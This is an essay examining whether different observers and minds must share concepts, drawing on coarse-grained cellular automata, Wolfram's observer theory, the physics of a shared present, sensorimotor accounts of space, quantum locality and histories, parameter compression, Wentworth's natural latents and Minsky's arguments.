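Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who classified the 256 rules by their behaviour, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its result faster than running it step by step. He proposed that such processes explain why complex systems are hard to model. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld object that physicists rarely need every detail. They ask whether a rule that is hard to predict cell by cell might still be easy to predict at a coarser scale.

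Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which replaces each block with a single symbol.
3. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks.
4. Check whether the new symbol of the middle block depends only on the three old symbols.

If the check passes, the symbols follow a rule of their own, and an observer can ignore the cells. Rosas and colleagues would call the blocks a closed level. If the check fails, one has to try another projection or block size.

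Rule 146 shows how this can work. Wolfram placed it in the class of rules whose behaviour looks random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001. Three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s, because no other row of five produces them. So a long run of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. If we write 1 for a block of 111 and 0 for any other block of three cells, the blocks obey rule 128, under which a symbol stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. An observer can then calculate, without simulating anything, that a run of 99 cells will shrink to one cell after 49 steps.

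The prediction is exact but usually not very informative. A block can still be 111 after six steps only if fifteen neighbouring cells all started as 1, which has a 1 in 32,768 chance of happening in a random row. The coarse picture soon goes blank, while the underlying cells continue their irregular pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and is therefore irreducible. With blocks of five cells, rule 110 reduces to rule 0, which turns every symbol into 0. Song and Grochow (2020) explain in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that a reduction to rule 0 means only that some pattern of cells never appears once the rule has run. For rule 110, that pattern is 01010. Rule 54 also reduces to rule 0, but an observer learns nothing about its gliders from that reduction.

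The sixteen failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the variants that swap left with right or 0 with 1. Song and Grochow used a faster search to check every projection to another elementary rule for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for these sixteen rules. Nobody has proved that the sixteen can't be coarse-grained with larger blocks.

These results show that a system can be irreducible in detail yet predictable at a coarser level. They give weaker support to the idea that a useful coarse description always exists, because the figure of 240 out of 256 includes trivial reductions as well as informative ones. The method also looks only at fixed blocks, so it is poorly suited to finding things that move. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest sorting systems by the kind of projection each requires, and ask whether some need projections that don't follow the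 layout of space.

### Wolfram's observer theory

In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram describes an observer as something that takes in a vast number of possible inputs and treats most of them as equivalent, so that a finite mind can deal with what remains. He claims that the core laws of twentieth-century physics (general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics) seem to follow from two features of observers like us, our limited computing power and our belief that we persist through time.

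Much of this is familiar from statistical mechanics. Treating inputs as equivalent is coarse-graining, and his main example is a piston that registers the pressure of a gas. He explains that the piston moves as one rigid object because the forces inside it are much stronger than those between it and the gas. This is sound physics, but it has nothing to do with computing power, because the physical coupling determines the variables, as in Rovelli's account of entropy.

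In Wolfram's account of the second law, the molecules follow simple laws, but working out their paths takes more computation than we can perform, so we describe their motion as random. This may explain why we use probabilities, but not why entropy increases towards the future. Newton's laws are as easy to run backwards as forwards, so an observer that can't trace the molecules into the future can't trace them into the past either. If it treats their present arrangement as random, it should conclude that entropy was higher yesterday and will be higher tomorrow. To avoid this conclusion, Wolfram needs a further assumption, such as the low-entropy beginning of the universe that Goldstein and colleagues defend.

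Some rules are harder to run backwards than forwards. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30, the networks predicted the later row as well as possible but always fell short when recovering the earlier one. Limits on computing power might define a direction of time if the basic laws of physics were like rule 30, but the known laws of motion are not.

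Wolfram's explanation of general relativity and quantum mechanics depends on his own Physics Project. In that model, space is a network of discrete "atoms of space" that simple rules keep rewriting. The rules can apply in many different orders, producing many branching histories. Observers with limited computing power average over the network and experience smooth space. Because they believe that they persist, they also merge the branches into a single history. The deepest level of the model is what he calls the ruliad, the combined result of all possible computations, and he attributes everything specific about the world we perceive to how we sample it.

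None of this is part of established physics, and deriving laws we already know is weak evidence for it. Better evidence would be a measurement for which the network model and the accepted theories predict different results. The ruliad makes the problem worse because, if it contains every possible computation, some observer could find almost any set of laws in it, and the theory then depends entirely on deriving our laws from the two features of observers.

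If that derivation succeeded, it would be a strong argument for the convergence claim, because every bounded observer that took itself to persist would live under the same basic laws. These observers might still use different variables. A tick, for example, has far less computing power than a physicist and doesn't use general relativity.

### Larger brains

In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asks what a mind with many more than our roughly 100 billion neurons would be like. He argues that any irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features simple enough to predict without simulating the whole system. Brains survive by finding some of these pockets, and words name the ones that people want to talk about. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words. A larger brain might have millions, and so a more precise model of the world.

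He adds that artificial networks can already contain millions of clusters of activity that work like concepts, most of which have no name in any language. He leaves open whether these clusters would be useful outside the network where they arose.

The number of common words is poor evidence about brain size. A shared vocabulary has to be small enough for most people to learn. Specialists with ordinary brains add many thousands of terms, which they keep in books and databases. Wolfram also notes that abstraction keeps vocabularies small, since people can use "big cats" to talk about lions and tigers together.

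A pocket of regularity can also exist without an observer being able to find it. The output of a pseudorandom generator is completely regular to anyone who has the seed. If such generators exist, then by definition no observer with feasible computing power can, without the seed, find a regularity that noticeably improves its predictions. A brain a thousand times the size of ours would do no better against a seed ten bits longer, because the extra bits make the search 1,024 times as long.

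The rule 54 experiment suggests that, where a mind can find the regularities, more computing power would at first give it more concepts but might later let it manage with far fewer. Finzi and colleagues expect natural data to stay in the range where concepts increase, because simulating nature from its basic laws takes too much computation. Wolfram's guess about larger vocabularies is reasonable on that assumption. But a larger mind might replace our concepts instead of adding to them. The step-by-step networks that performed best with large amounts of computation probably didn't use the gliders that the smaller ones seem to have relied on.

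## Space and the present moment as products of an observer's body and speed

A mind with more computing power than ours could keep more concepts or think faster. If it thought fast enough, light would take a noticeable time to cross a room, and the mind would have to calculate what was happening "now" at the far end. How much of the world an observer can treat as present therefore depends on its speed and size. Its idea of space may similarly depend on how its body moves. Some physicists have asked whether even the division of the world into separate parts depends on the observer.

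### How far a shared present reaches

Light crosses a ten-metre room in 33 nanoseconds (ns). According to Hartle's *The Physics of 'Now'*, people need about a tenth of a second to tell two visual signals apart, which is three million times as long. A person can therefore ignore light's delay and treat everything in view as happening at once. Wolfram argues in *On the Nature of Time* that this gap is why we see the world as a sequence of states of space. He also considers a brain that runs a million times faster. It would need 100 ns to take in a new image, and light travels 30 metres in that time.

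| Observers | Distance | Light's travel time | Observer's step | Travel time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in a room | 10 m | 33 ns | 100 ms | 0.0000003 |
| Two people on opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 ms | 100 ms | 0.67 |
| One person on the Earth, one on the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 100 ms | 13 |
| Two fast minds in a room | 10 m | 33 ns | 100 ns | 0.33 |
| Two fast minds at opposite ends of a city | 10 km | 33 μs | 100 ns | 330 |

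Two minds running a million times faster than ours would have to be within a hundredth of a millimetre of each other to share a present as precisely as two people in a room do. They couldn't run much faster than that without also being physically smaller than we are. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a human brain running a million times faster would need signals that travelled at about a third of the speed of light.

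The sense an observer relies on matters too. Sound travels only 34 metres in a tenth of a second, so a human-speed observer that relied on hearing would have nearly as much trouble in a large hall as the fast minds. PBS's *There Is No Now* gives the example of two lightning strikes miles apart, which can look simultaneous but wouldn't sound simultaneous.

According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and the laws of physics give no reason to prefer one observer's answer. For two people ten metres apart, the range of possible disagreement is 67 ns, the time light takes to travel from one to the other and back. For two planets 60,000 light years apart, it is 120,000 years.

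The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield discussed the conditions for a common present in *Seeing the present* (1984), and both Hartle and the philosopher Craig Callender credit him. The central idea, as Balashov, in *What Makes Time Special?*, a review of Callender's 2017 book of that name, describes it, is that most of the things people see, touch and talk about change slowly compared with the delays. If someone says that the kettle is boiling, it is still boiling when the listener hears this. Hartle, a physicist, states the conditions in a form that applies to any group of observers:

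1. The things they care about change slowly compared with their step.
2. They move relative to each other much more slowly than light.
3. Light travels between them in much less than one step.

Two robots that meet these conditions can check that they share a present. One sends a description of its latest image, and the other compares this with its own latest image and replies.

Hartle's example of a group that fails the third condition is an empire that spans the galaxy. A newsreader in the capital wants to report the events of the last 24 hours, but the latest news from the edge is 60,000 years old by the galaxy's standard of time. By the standard of a fast enough spaceship, the same events happened within the last day. Navigation satellites have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They aim to locate things to within a few metres, which light crosses in about 10 ns, but light can take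 more than a tenth of a second to travel between two satellites. Their engineers solved this by adopting a convention that every satellite broadcasts the time of a clock at sea level.

Two fast minds could likewise agree to use the time on a clock fixed to the ground. This would settle what "now" means at the other end of the city, but they would still learn of events there 330 steps late. They would have to predict the city's present state, while a person looking down from a hill can see it.

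### Why people agree about now but not about here

People in the same room can disagree about which events are simultaneous, and differences between their brains contribute far more to this than the travel time of light. Callender, in *Time Lost, Time Regained*, describes an experiment in which one person was most likely to judge a flash and a sound simultaneous when the sound came 21 milliseconds before the flash. For another person, the flash had to come 150 milliseconds before the sound. The difference between these timings is 171 milliseconds, about five million times as long as light takes to cross the room.

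People rarely notice such differences, because most events they discuss last much longer than a flash in a laboratory. In another study that Callender cites, people agreed better about simultaneity as the experimenters lengthened the signals from 9 to 40 and then to 500 milliseconds. The brain also processes sound signals faster than visual ones, which makes up for sound travelling more slowly than light. Balashov reports that the two effects cancel at a distance of about ten metres.

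Callender (2007), in *The Common Now*, asks why people take the present to be a feature of the world but don't think the same of "here". His answer is that we often disagree about spatial perspective but almost never about what is happening now. At dinner, the fork on my right is on the left of the person opposite, so nobody supposes that the world has a right-hand side. But we can't turn round in time as we can in space, and fast signals keep our reports of the present consistent, so we assume that the present is a feature of the world. Hofer-Szabó (2025), in *The physics of "here" and "now"*, suggests that under different physical conditions, observers could be forced to share a common "here" instead.

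Balashov objects that this explains why people agree about the present, but not why one set of events seems to be happening rather than an earlier set on which they also agreed. Savitt, in his review of *What Makes Time Special?*, points out that the model robot in Callender's account receives one image after another, so time already passes in its world. These objections concern whether Callender has explained the passage of time, and do not affect the simpler claim that speed and distance limit how far a shared present can reach.

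### Must an observer live in the present?

Hartle's own robot has a row of memory registers. At each step it puts a new image in the first register, moves the older images along and deletes the last. One process uses all the images to update a simplified model of the surroundings. Another uses only that model and the newest image to decide what to do. The robot's "present" is whatever the first register contains, and its "past" is the rest of the row. Hartle then changes the wiring:

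- A "split screen" robot decides using the newest image and one from some time ago, both equally vivid.
- An "always behind" robot decides using an image several steps old, while newer ones are already in its memory.
- A "no schema" robot builds no model and uses every stored image equally.

The laws of physics allow all three robots, but Hartle doubts that any of them would evolve. A frog trying to catch a fly needs to know the fly's position and velocity now. The fly's position ten seconds ago is little use, because the forces on the fly depend on what is near it in space and time. If forces depended on where things had been a fixed time earlier, evolution might favour the split-screen robot. Hartle conjectures that every small observer under local laws will divide time into past, present and future.

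That is a version of the convergence claim, and the frog example makes it plausible for hunters and their prey. It is less convincing for slow observers. A plant that flowers when days reach a certain length would lose little if its information were a few hours old. *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot* (2018) discusses demonstrating Hartle's model with a real machine, but a machine can show only that a design works. Testing the conjecture would require finding out how a wide range of evolved creatures use old and new information.

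### Space as the changes a body can undo

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) how a mind that receives only sensations could arrive at the idea of space. If a cup slides to the left, the sensations from the eye change, but turning the eye to the left restores them. If the tea in the cup changes colour, no movement restores the old sensations. Poincaré called the first a change of position and the second a change of state. He thought geometry describes how the movements that undo changes combine. A creature that couldn't move couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart, and so would have no idea of space.

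Terekhov and O'Regan (2013), in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, apply this to an agent with a single light receptor. In a simplified version, a muscle moves the receptor past a painted wall. The agent receives only a muscle reading and the brightness that goes with it, not the receptor's position. Suppose the muscle readings are 2, 5, 11 and 20 at four equally spaced places. The agent scans the wall, the wall slides by one place, and the agent scans again.

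| Muscle reading | Brightness before | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 11 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 |

After the wall slides by one place, the agent senses at muscle reading 5 what it used to sense at 2, at 11 what it used to sense at 5, and at 20 what it used to sense at 11. If someone repaints the wall and slides it again, every brightness is different, but the rule 2 → 5 → 11 → 20 still holds. Applying the rule twice compensates for a slide of two places. The agent can also treat the three steps in the rule as equal, although the muscle readings differ by 3, 6 and 9. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent with no prior knowledge of space can infer distances and which places are neighbours from changes that either it or its surroundings could have produced.

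The rule doesn't depend on the sensor. If an engineer replaced the light receptor with a thermometer on the same muscle, the agent would find the same rule from warm and cold patches. Two observers that share no senses could therefore agree about space, which supports the convergence claim for observers that move similarly.

This works only if the wall's pattern is varied enough, though. If the wall is grey all over, any rule fits. If its pattern repeats every three places, a slide of one place looks the same as a slide of four, and the agent may mistake the line for a ring. A body can also complicate the problem, because an arm with several joints can put an eye in the same place in many ways. The agent in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) knows only its motor commands and sensations, and has to build a picture of its position in space from them.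 It can do so by grouping the commands that give the same sensations whatever the surroundings. Causal states are formed in a similar way, by merging histories that give the same forecast.

### Counting the dimensions

David Philipona, O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal showed in *Is There Something Out There?* (2003) how an agent could work out the number of dimensions. They simulated agents with eyes on a jointed arm, surrounded by lamps. The agent records many small changes in all its sensors and counts the independent ways in which they vary. It does this three times:

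- p is the count when only the agent moves.
- e is the count when the agent stays still and only the surroundings change.
- b is the count when both change together.

Changes that either side could have produced appear in both p and e but only once in b. The number of independent changes that the agent can undo by moving is therefore

d = p + e − b

A rigid body can move in one independent way on a line, three on a flat surface (two directions and a turn) and six in ordinary space, so an agent that finds d = 3 is probably on a flat surface. The table gives the counts for an agent that is on a flat surface and can sense the distance and direction of every lamp.

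| Agent and surroundings | p | e | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and turns, three lamps | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Moves but can't turn, three lamps | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Can't move at all, three lamps | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Moves and turns, one lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moves, turns and adjusts its pupil, three lamps that brighten and dim together | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Only the first agent gets the expected answer. With one lamp, the agent can make up for a turn by moving sideways, so it can't tell the two apart. In the last row, widening the pupil makes up for dimmer lamps, so the agent counts brightness as one more direction in which things can move. The agent can't tell from the numbers that this direction differs from the others without a further test, such as checking whether turning round ever exchanges brightness with distance.

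Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that the idea of space could arise without any real physical space. An example with sound makes this believable. If an agent could tune its ear up and down, and the notes around it often rose or fell together, pitch would be a line it moved along. But the word "invention" in their title is too strong, because the agent at the wall can't choose its rule. Its muscle and the wall together fix the rule as 2 → 5 → 11 → 20. The simulations show only that an agent could learn about space in this way. Real animals may inherit much of what the agent has to discover.

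### Can energy levels fix the parts of the world?

The designers of the simulations made the lamps and the wall separate things. In quantum mechanics, it isn't obvious that a system comes with such parts. A mathematical object called the Hamiltonian determines a system's possible energies and how the system changes. Physicists usually write it in terms of parts, such as atoms, and call it local if each of its terms involves only a few parts, often close neighbours. The same Hamiltonian can also be written in terms of other parts, but then every part will usually seem to affect every other.

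Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard ask in *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) whether someone with nothing but the list of energy levels could work out the local parts. A count for a small system suggests why this may be possible:

1. Ten tiny magnets in a row, each with two basic states, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energy levels.
2. If each magnet interacts only with its neighbours, 112 numbers specify the Hamiltonian completely.
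3. These 112 numbers have to produce all 1,024 levels, so most lists of 1,024 energies don't come from any such row.
4. When a list does come from one, it would take a coincidence for a second, different set of local parts to give exactly the same list.

Cotler and his colleagues present evidence, but not a complete proof, that such coincidences are rare. One of their results assumes that at least one system has a single local description. One such system is enough because, if the exceptions all satisfy some equation and a single system violates it, the exceptions make up a negligible share of all systems, as a line takes up none of the area of a page.

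Physicists call the exceptions dualities. The best-known one involves a row of magnets in a sideways magnetic field. One observer records whether each magnet points up or down, and another records whether each pair of neighbours matches. For the row up, up, down, up, the second observer records match, differ, differ. If the third magnet flips, the first observer registers one change and the second registers two. Yet the Hamiltonian has the same form in both descriptions, apart from details at the ends of the row, with the strengths of the field and the interaction swapped. There is no more reason to call one set of parts real than the other. In a more extreme case, which physicists have tested in many ways but not proved, a theory with gravity is equivalent to a theory without gravity that has one fewer dimension of space.

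No observer could find the parts of a large system from its energy levels, because there are too many levels. A system of 300 magnets has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result therefore concerns what the world determines, whether or not anyone can discover it. It also applies to exact descriptions, while real observers need only good approximations. In 2023, Nicolas Loizeau, Flaviano Morone and Dries Sels reported that even a random Hamiltonian can come very close to one in which parts interact only in pairs, if the parts are chosen carefully. The pairs needn't be neighbours, but the finding still makes it less certain that an observer with limited precision would find only one workable set of parts.

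Other researchers divide a system into parts according to what an observer can do with them. A physicist can divide a hydrogen atom into an electron and a proton, which attract each other. The atom can also be divided into the motion of the whole atom and the electron's position relative to the proton, which don't affect each other if nothing disturbs the atom. Someone tracking the atom's flight needs only its overall motion, while someone studying the light it gives off mainly needs the electron's relative position. Paolo Zanardi, Daniel Lidar and Seth Lloyd argued in 2004 that the available interactions and measurements determine how a quantum system divides into parts. Their argument resembles Robertson and Prunkl's view that entropy is relative to an agent's resources.

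In *Quantum Mereology* (2021), Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh try to divide a quantum system into parts without referring to an observer. They look for the division in which one part follows a nearly classical path and its quantum correlations with the rest grow as slowly as possible. This is a sensible way to find parts that a creature like us could track, but it assumes that observers need classical behaviour.

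### Observers in incompatible histories

Hartle and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann raised the more radical possibility that observers in the same quantum world could use incompatible classical descriptions. In their approach, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of events, called histories. It can do this only for sets of histories that don't interfere with each other, so that the probabilities add up in the ordinary way. Many sets meet this condition, and some can't be combined with each other.

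Suppose a physicist prepares a particle with its spin pointing right, later measures whether it points up or down, and finds that it points up. One acceptable set of histories implies that the spin certainly pointed right between preparation and measurement, and another implies that it certainly pointed up. No acceptable set contains both statements, so the two descriptions can't be combined the way the person's and the bacterium's readings of the gas could.

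Gell-Mann and Hartle use the term "quasiclassical realm" for a set of histories in which large-scale variables mostly follow laws like Newton's. Planets, tables and people belong to the usual one. In *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, they ask when two sets that look different are physically the same, since anyone counting realms must first remove the duplicates. If only one group of equivalent sets has a high degree of classical order, the usual realm is essentially unique. If there are several such groups, observers in different ones might each have a successful physics. Nobody has done this count for the actual universe.

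Gell-Mann and Hartle proposed that we experience the usual realm because observers evolve to exploit a particular realm. Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent argue in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* that Gell-Mann and Hartle are trying to hold two positions that can't be reconciled. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* describes these as the beliefs that all acceptable sets of histories are equal and that our own realm can be deduced. On this view, the theory needs an extra rule that selects a set. *The Nine Lives of Schroedinger's Cat* asks which realm we should use when we study the evolution of the observers. This is a serious problem because evolution is described in terms of bodies and offspring, which already belong to the usual realm.

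The criticism undermines the explanation of why we find ourselves in this realm, but it doesn't rule out other realms. But nobody has yet described one in enough detail to show that it could contain an observer. The row of magnets is better evidence that minds could divide the same world into different parts, because both descriptions of the magnets are known and work.

### Which parts of space an observer could do without

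Observers with different bodies seem more likely to disagree about distances than about which places are next to each other. Poincaré imagined a sphere that is hottest at the centre and coldest at the edge, in which every object shrinks as it cools. A ruler halfway to the edge is three-quarters as long as at the centre, and nine-tenths of the way out it is about a fifth as long. The inhabitants shrink too, so their steps get shorter as they walk outwards and they never reach the edge. They would conclude that their world is infinite, and their measurements would fit a non-Euclidean geometry. Someone outside would disagree with them about every distance but agree about which places are next to each other, and could translate their map into a Euclidean one.

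An observer can in principle choose how many dimensions to use in describing space. Wolfram notes that we could give every point in the world a single number instead of three coordinates, and asks whether some feature of ours makes us see three dimensions. One reason to avoid a single number is that prediction would take more computation. However one numbers the cells of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, some neighbouring cells will have numbers that differ by at least 1,000. A simple law, in which each cell depends on the cells beside it, then becomes a complicated one that links distant numbers. An observer with unlimited computing power could manage with either description, but a limited one has good reason to use as many dimensions as the interactions have, unless its body confines it to fewer. For example, a creature that lives on a rail and meets only what is on the rail needs one dimension.

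Nearness is the feature of space that an observer can least easily do without. Schulman and Gaveau recovered the layout of a ring from the speed at which a particle spreads, and the agent at the wall recovered the order of places from its own movements. Both methods work because things mostly affect what is close to them and bodies move through neighbouring places. An observer that has to catch food, avoid collisions or predict where a disturbance will spread will therefore probably represent nearness in some form, as will a tick that has to find its way to the tip of a twig. A chemical sensor fixed in a well-stirred tank has no use for nearness, because every place in the tank is the same.

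## Formal arguments for and against the claim that different minds must share concepts

Things mostly affect what is close to them, so information about a distant event reaches an observer through many intermediate steps, and most of the detail is lost along the way. If the same few facts reach every observer, different minds may have little choice about which variables to use. Several researchers have tried to prove this. Others argue that evolution shapes each species' perception to fit its own needs, which would leave little reason to expect different species to share concepts.

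### What a distant observer can't find out

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, calculated how quickly detail disappears as particles spread out. In their model, the particles start at one site in a row. At each step, they stay put or hop one, two or three sites to the left or right, with a separate rate for each of these seven options. After one step, an observer can read off all seven rates, because each equals the density of particles at one site. After many steps, their distribution depends mainly on three combinations of the rates, which set how fast the particles multiply, drift and spread.

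Two simple rules show what gets lost. Under rule A, a particle always hops one site, left or right with equal probability. Under rule B, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two sites, left or right with equal probability. Neither rule produces drift, and the average squared hop is 1 for both, so the particles spread at the same rate.

| Steps taken | Particles at the starting site, rule A | Particles at the starting site, rule B |
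|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 59.4% |
| 100 | 7.96% | 7.99% |

An observer can identify the rule from a single particle after one step, but after a hundred steps it would need roughly 50,000 particles before the evidence typically favoured the right rule by even three to one.

Machta and colleagues compared models from several sciences and found that in each, a few combinations of parameters control almost everything an experiment measures, while the others matter progressively less. In some models, estimating one of the least important combinations as precisely as the most important one would take about ten billion times as much data.

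Physicists use renormalisation to find which combinations of parameters matter. They replace the smallest parts of a system with larger blocks, work out the law that the blocks obey, and repeat. Some parameters shrink at every round and soon stop mattering. Machta and colleagues checked this on a 64-by-64 grid of tiny magnets with thirteen parameters, one for an outside field and twelve for the pulls between nearby magnets. As they hid more of the grid, only two combinations stayed easy to measure, the outside field and how far the temperature was from the critical point, where the grid begins to magnetise by itself. The large-scale fluctuations of fluids near their own critical points follow the same statistics. This partly answers the question Shalizi and Moore left open of why a few variables are useful in systems whose microscopic workings have little in common.

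*Invariance before structure* (2026) uses the same insensitivity to explain why neural networks with different designs tend to form similar representations. But the insensitivity depends on the observer. When Machta and colleagues observed the particles after a single step, all seven parameters were equally easy to measure. When they observed every magnet near the critical point, two combinations of parameters already stood out, but the rest all mattered to a similar degree. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) argues more generally that, without observations, a model's parameters have no natural measure of distance, so no parameter matters more than another. The result therefore applies to observers much larger and slower than the details. It also limits what these observers can know but doesn't determine how they encode it. One observer could track drift and spread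 separately, while another tracked two mixtures of them.

### Wentworth's natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis proposes that most minds will nevertheless settle on the same variables. First, as LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes it, the information about a system that matters far away from it is, for most systems, much smaller than a full description of the system. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries, which are the concepts that people typically use. Wentworth adds that something like the first part must hold often for science to work the way it does.

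*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could predict the effects of the cat's position and direction, but not those of each hair's movement. Almost any other creature near the cat would need the same two facts, whatever its goals.

Wentworth's telephone theorem describes what information survives over long distances. If people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each mishears it one time in ten, the first listener is right 90 per cent of the time, the tenth 55 per cent and the twentieth 51 per cent. A message that everyone repeats perfectly survives a line of any length. The theorem generalises this to any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start falls towards a fixed amount, which then passes along almost without loss.

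This describes the limit of infinite distance, but Chan and colleagues point out that most useful concepts apply at much shorter distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing beside it, but information about that speed doesn't reach another galaxy. They also note that the theorems don't show that the surviving information is small, or that it comes in separate concepts. For example, a gear's speed and its temperature can both survive, but so can any mixture of the two.

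### One coin and two models

A later theorem needs no infinite distance. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. They may explain those observations with completely different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
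- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

If Alice's variable Λ meets both conditions and Bob's variable meets at least mediation, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's. All the information X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Since X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ, Bob's variable must reveal it too.

The guarantee fails without redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it. If X₁ doesn't reveal Λ, Bob lacks Alice's concept. When both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's, so the two variables differ only in their labels.

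Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches, and Alice's variable is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given the kind of coin. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches.

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind after one batch (bits) |
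|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.0027 |

Bob has never thought about kinds of coin and only remembers each flip in the first batch. With ten flips, his record is almost always enough to identify the kind of coin, so he could learn Alice's concept without new data. With one flip, the record leaves nearly half a bit of uncertainty about the kind, and Alice has no guarantee that Bob could learn her concept from it.

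Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still approximately holds when the conditions have small errors. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, the uncertainty it leaves about Alice's is at most twice the redundancy error, or 0.0054 bits for batches of ten. In their own example, a coin may have any bias, and Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. Her variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

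Temperature works the same way. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives the same reading, and for someone who knows the temperature, examining the molecules in one chunk gives almost no help in predicting those in a distant chunk. Two observers who make the same detailed predictions about both chunks must therefore have the information that determines the temperature.

An observer can have the information without having a usable concept. Chan and colleagues raised this problem for the earlier results, and it applies here too. For example, if Bob's variable is the product of two large primes and Alice's is the smaller prime, his variable determines hers, but he may never be able to calculate it.

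The theorem also doesn't prove that either agent will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect that agents will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a mind that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable that every part of the data reveals, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible for animals and machines, but they are intuitions and not part of the proof.

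### Minsky's search through simple machines

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had earlier suggested a different reason why minds would find the same ideas. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) describes his attempt to list all possible computer programs, starting with the shortest. He wrote them as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which amounts to counting.

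Minsky inferred that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will come across counting long before it finds an alternative. He based this on what he called the sparseness principle, that when two relatively simple processes produce similar things, the things tend to be identical. His other examples illustrate how hard it is to alter arithmetic slightly. Leaving out the number 4 and setting 2 + 2 = 5 makes 5 even, and repairing the rest of the system only renames the old numbers. Making 139 and 145 the same number makes 6 equal 0 and 4 + 5 equal 3, so the system no longer works for counting objects such as sheep.

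He extended the argument to objects, causes and goals by appealing to limited resources. He argued that whole scenes almost never repeat, so a mind has to group their features into objects to learn from experience. Li gives the same reason for coarse-graining.

The argument works best for arithmetic, the only idea that Minsky examined in detail. Even for arithmetic, the order of the search depends on the language of the programs. A Turing machine works on strings of symbols, so lengthening a string is easy for it, and another kind of machine might reach counting later. The argument for objects shows that a limited mind must group features somehow, but many different groupings would save memory. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and acknowledged that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, while it is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings.

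### What the agents must already have in common

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂. Chan and colleagues had already objected that the results depend on this division. They give the example of two particles on a line. Suppose the particles are equally likely to be at (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) or (−3, −1). If Alice describes each particle by its position, either position determines the other, so the two share 2 bits of information and she has a 2-bit natural latent. If Bob uses the midpoint and the signed separation, each is either 2 or −2, and knowing one does not help him predict the other, so he has no shared information for a latent to explain.

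A defender of the hypothesis can reply that one division is more natural than the others, because forces act locally and a sense organ samples one small region at a time. This is a good argument against arbitrary mixtures of distant variables, but a weaker one against the midpoint and separation, which physicists use all the time. It is also weaker against the row of magnets in a sideways field, because an observer who records single magnets and one who records whether neighbours match both have local descriptions.

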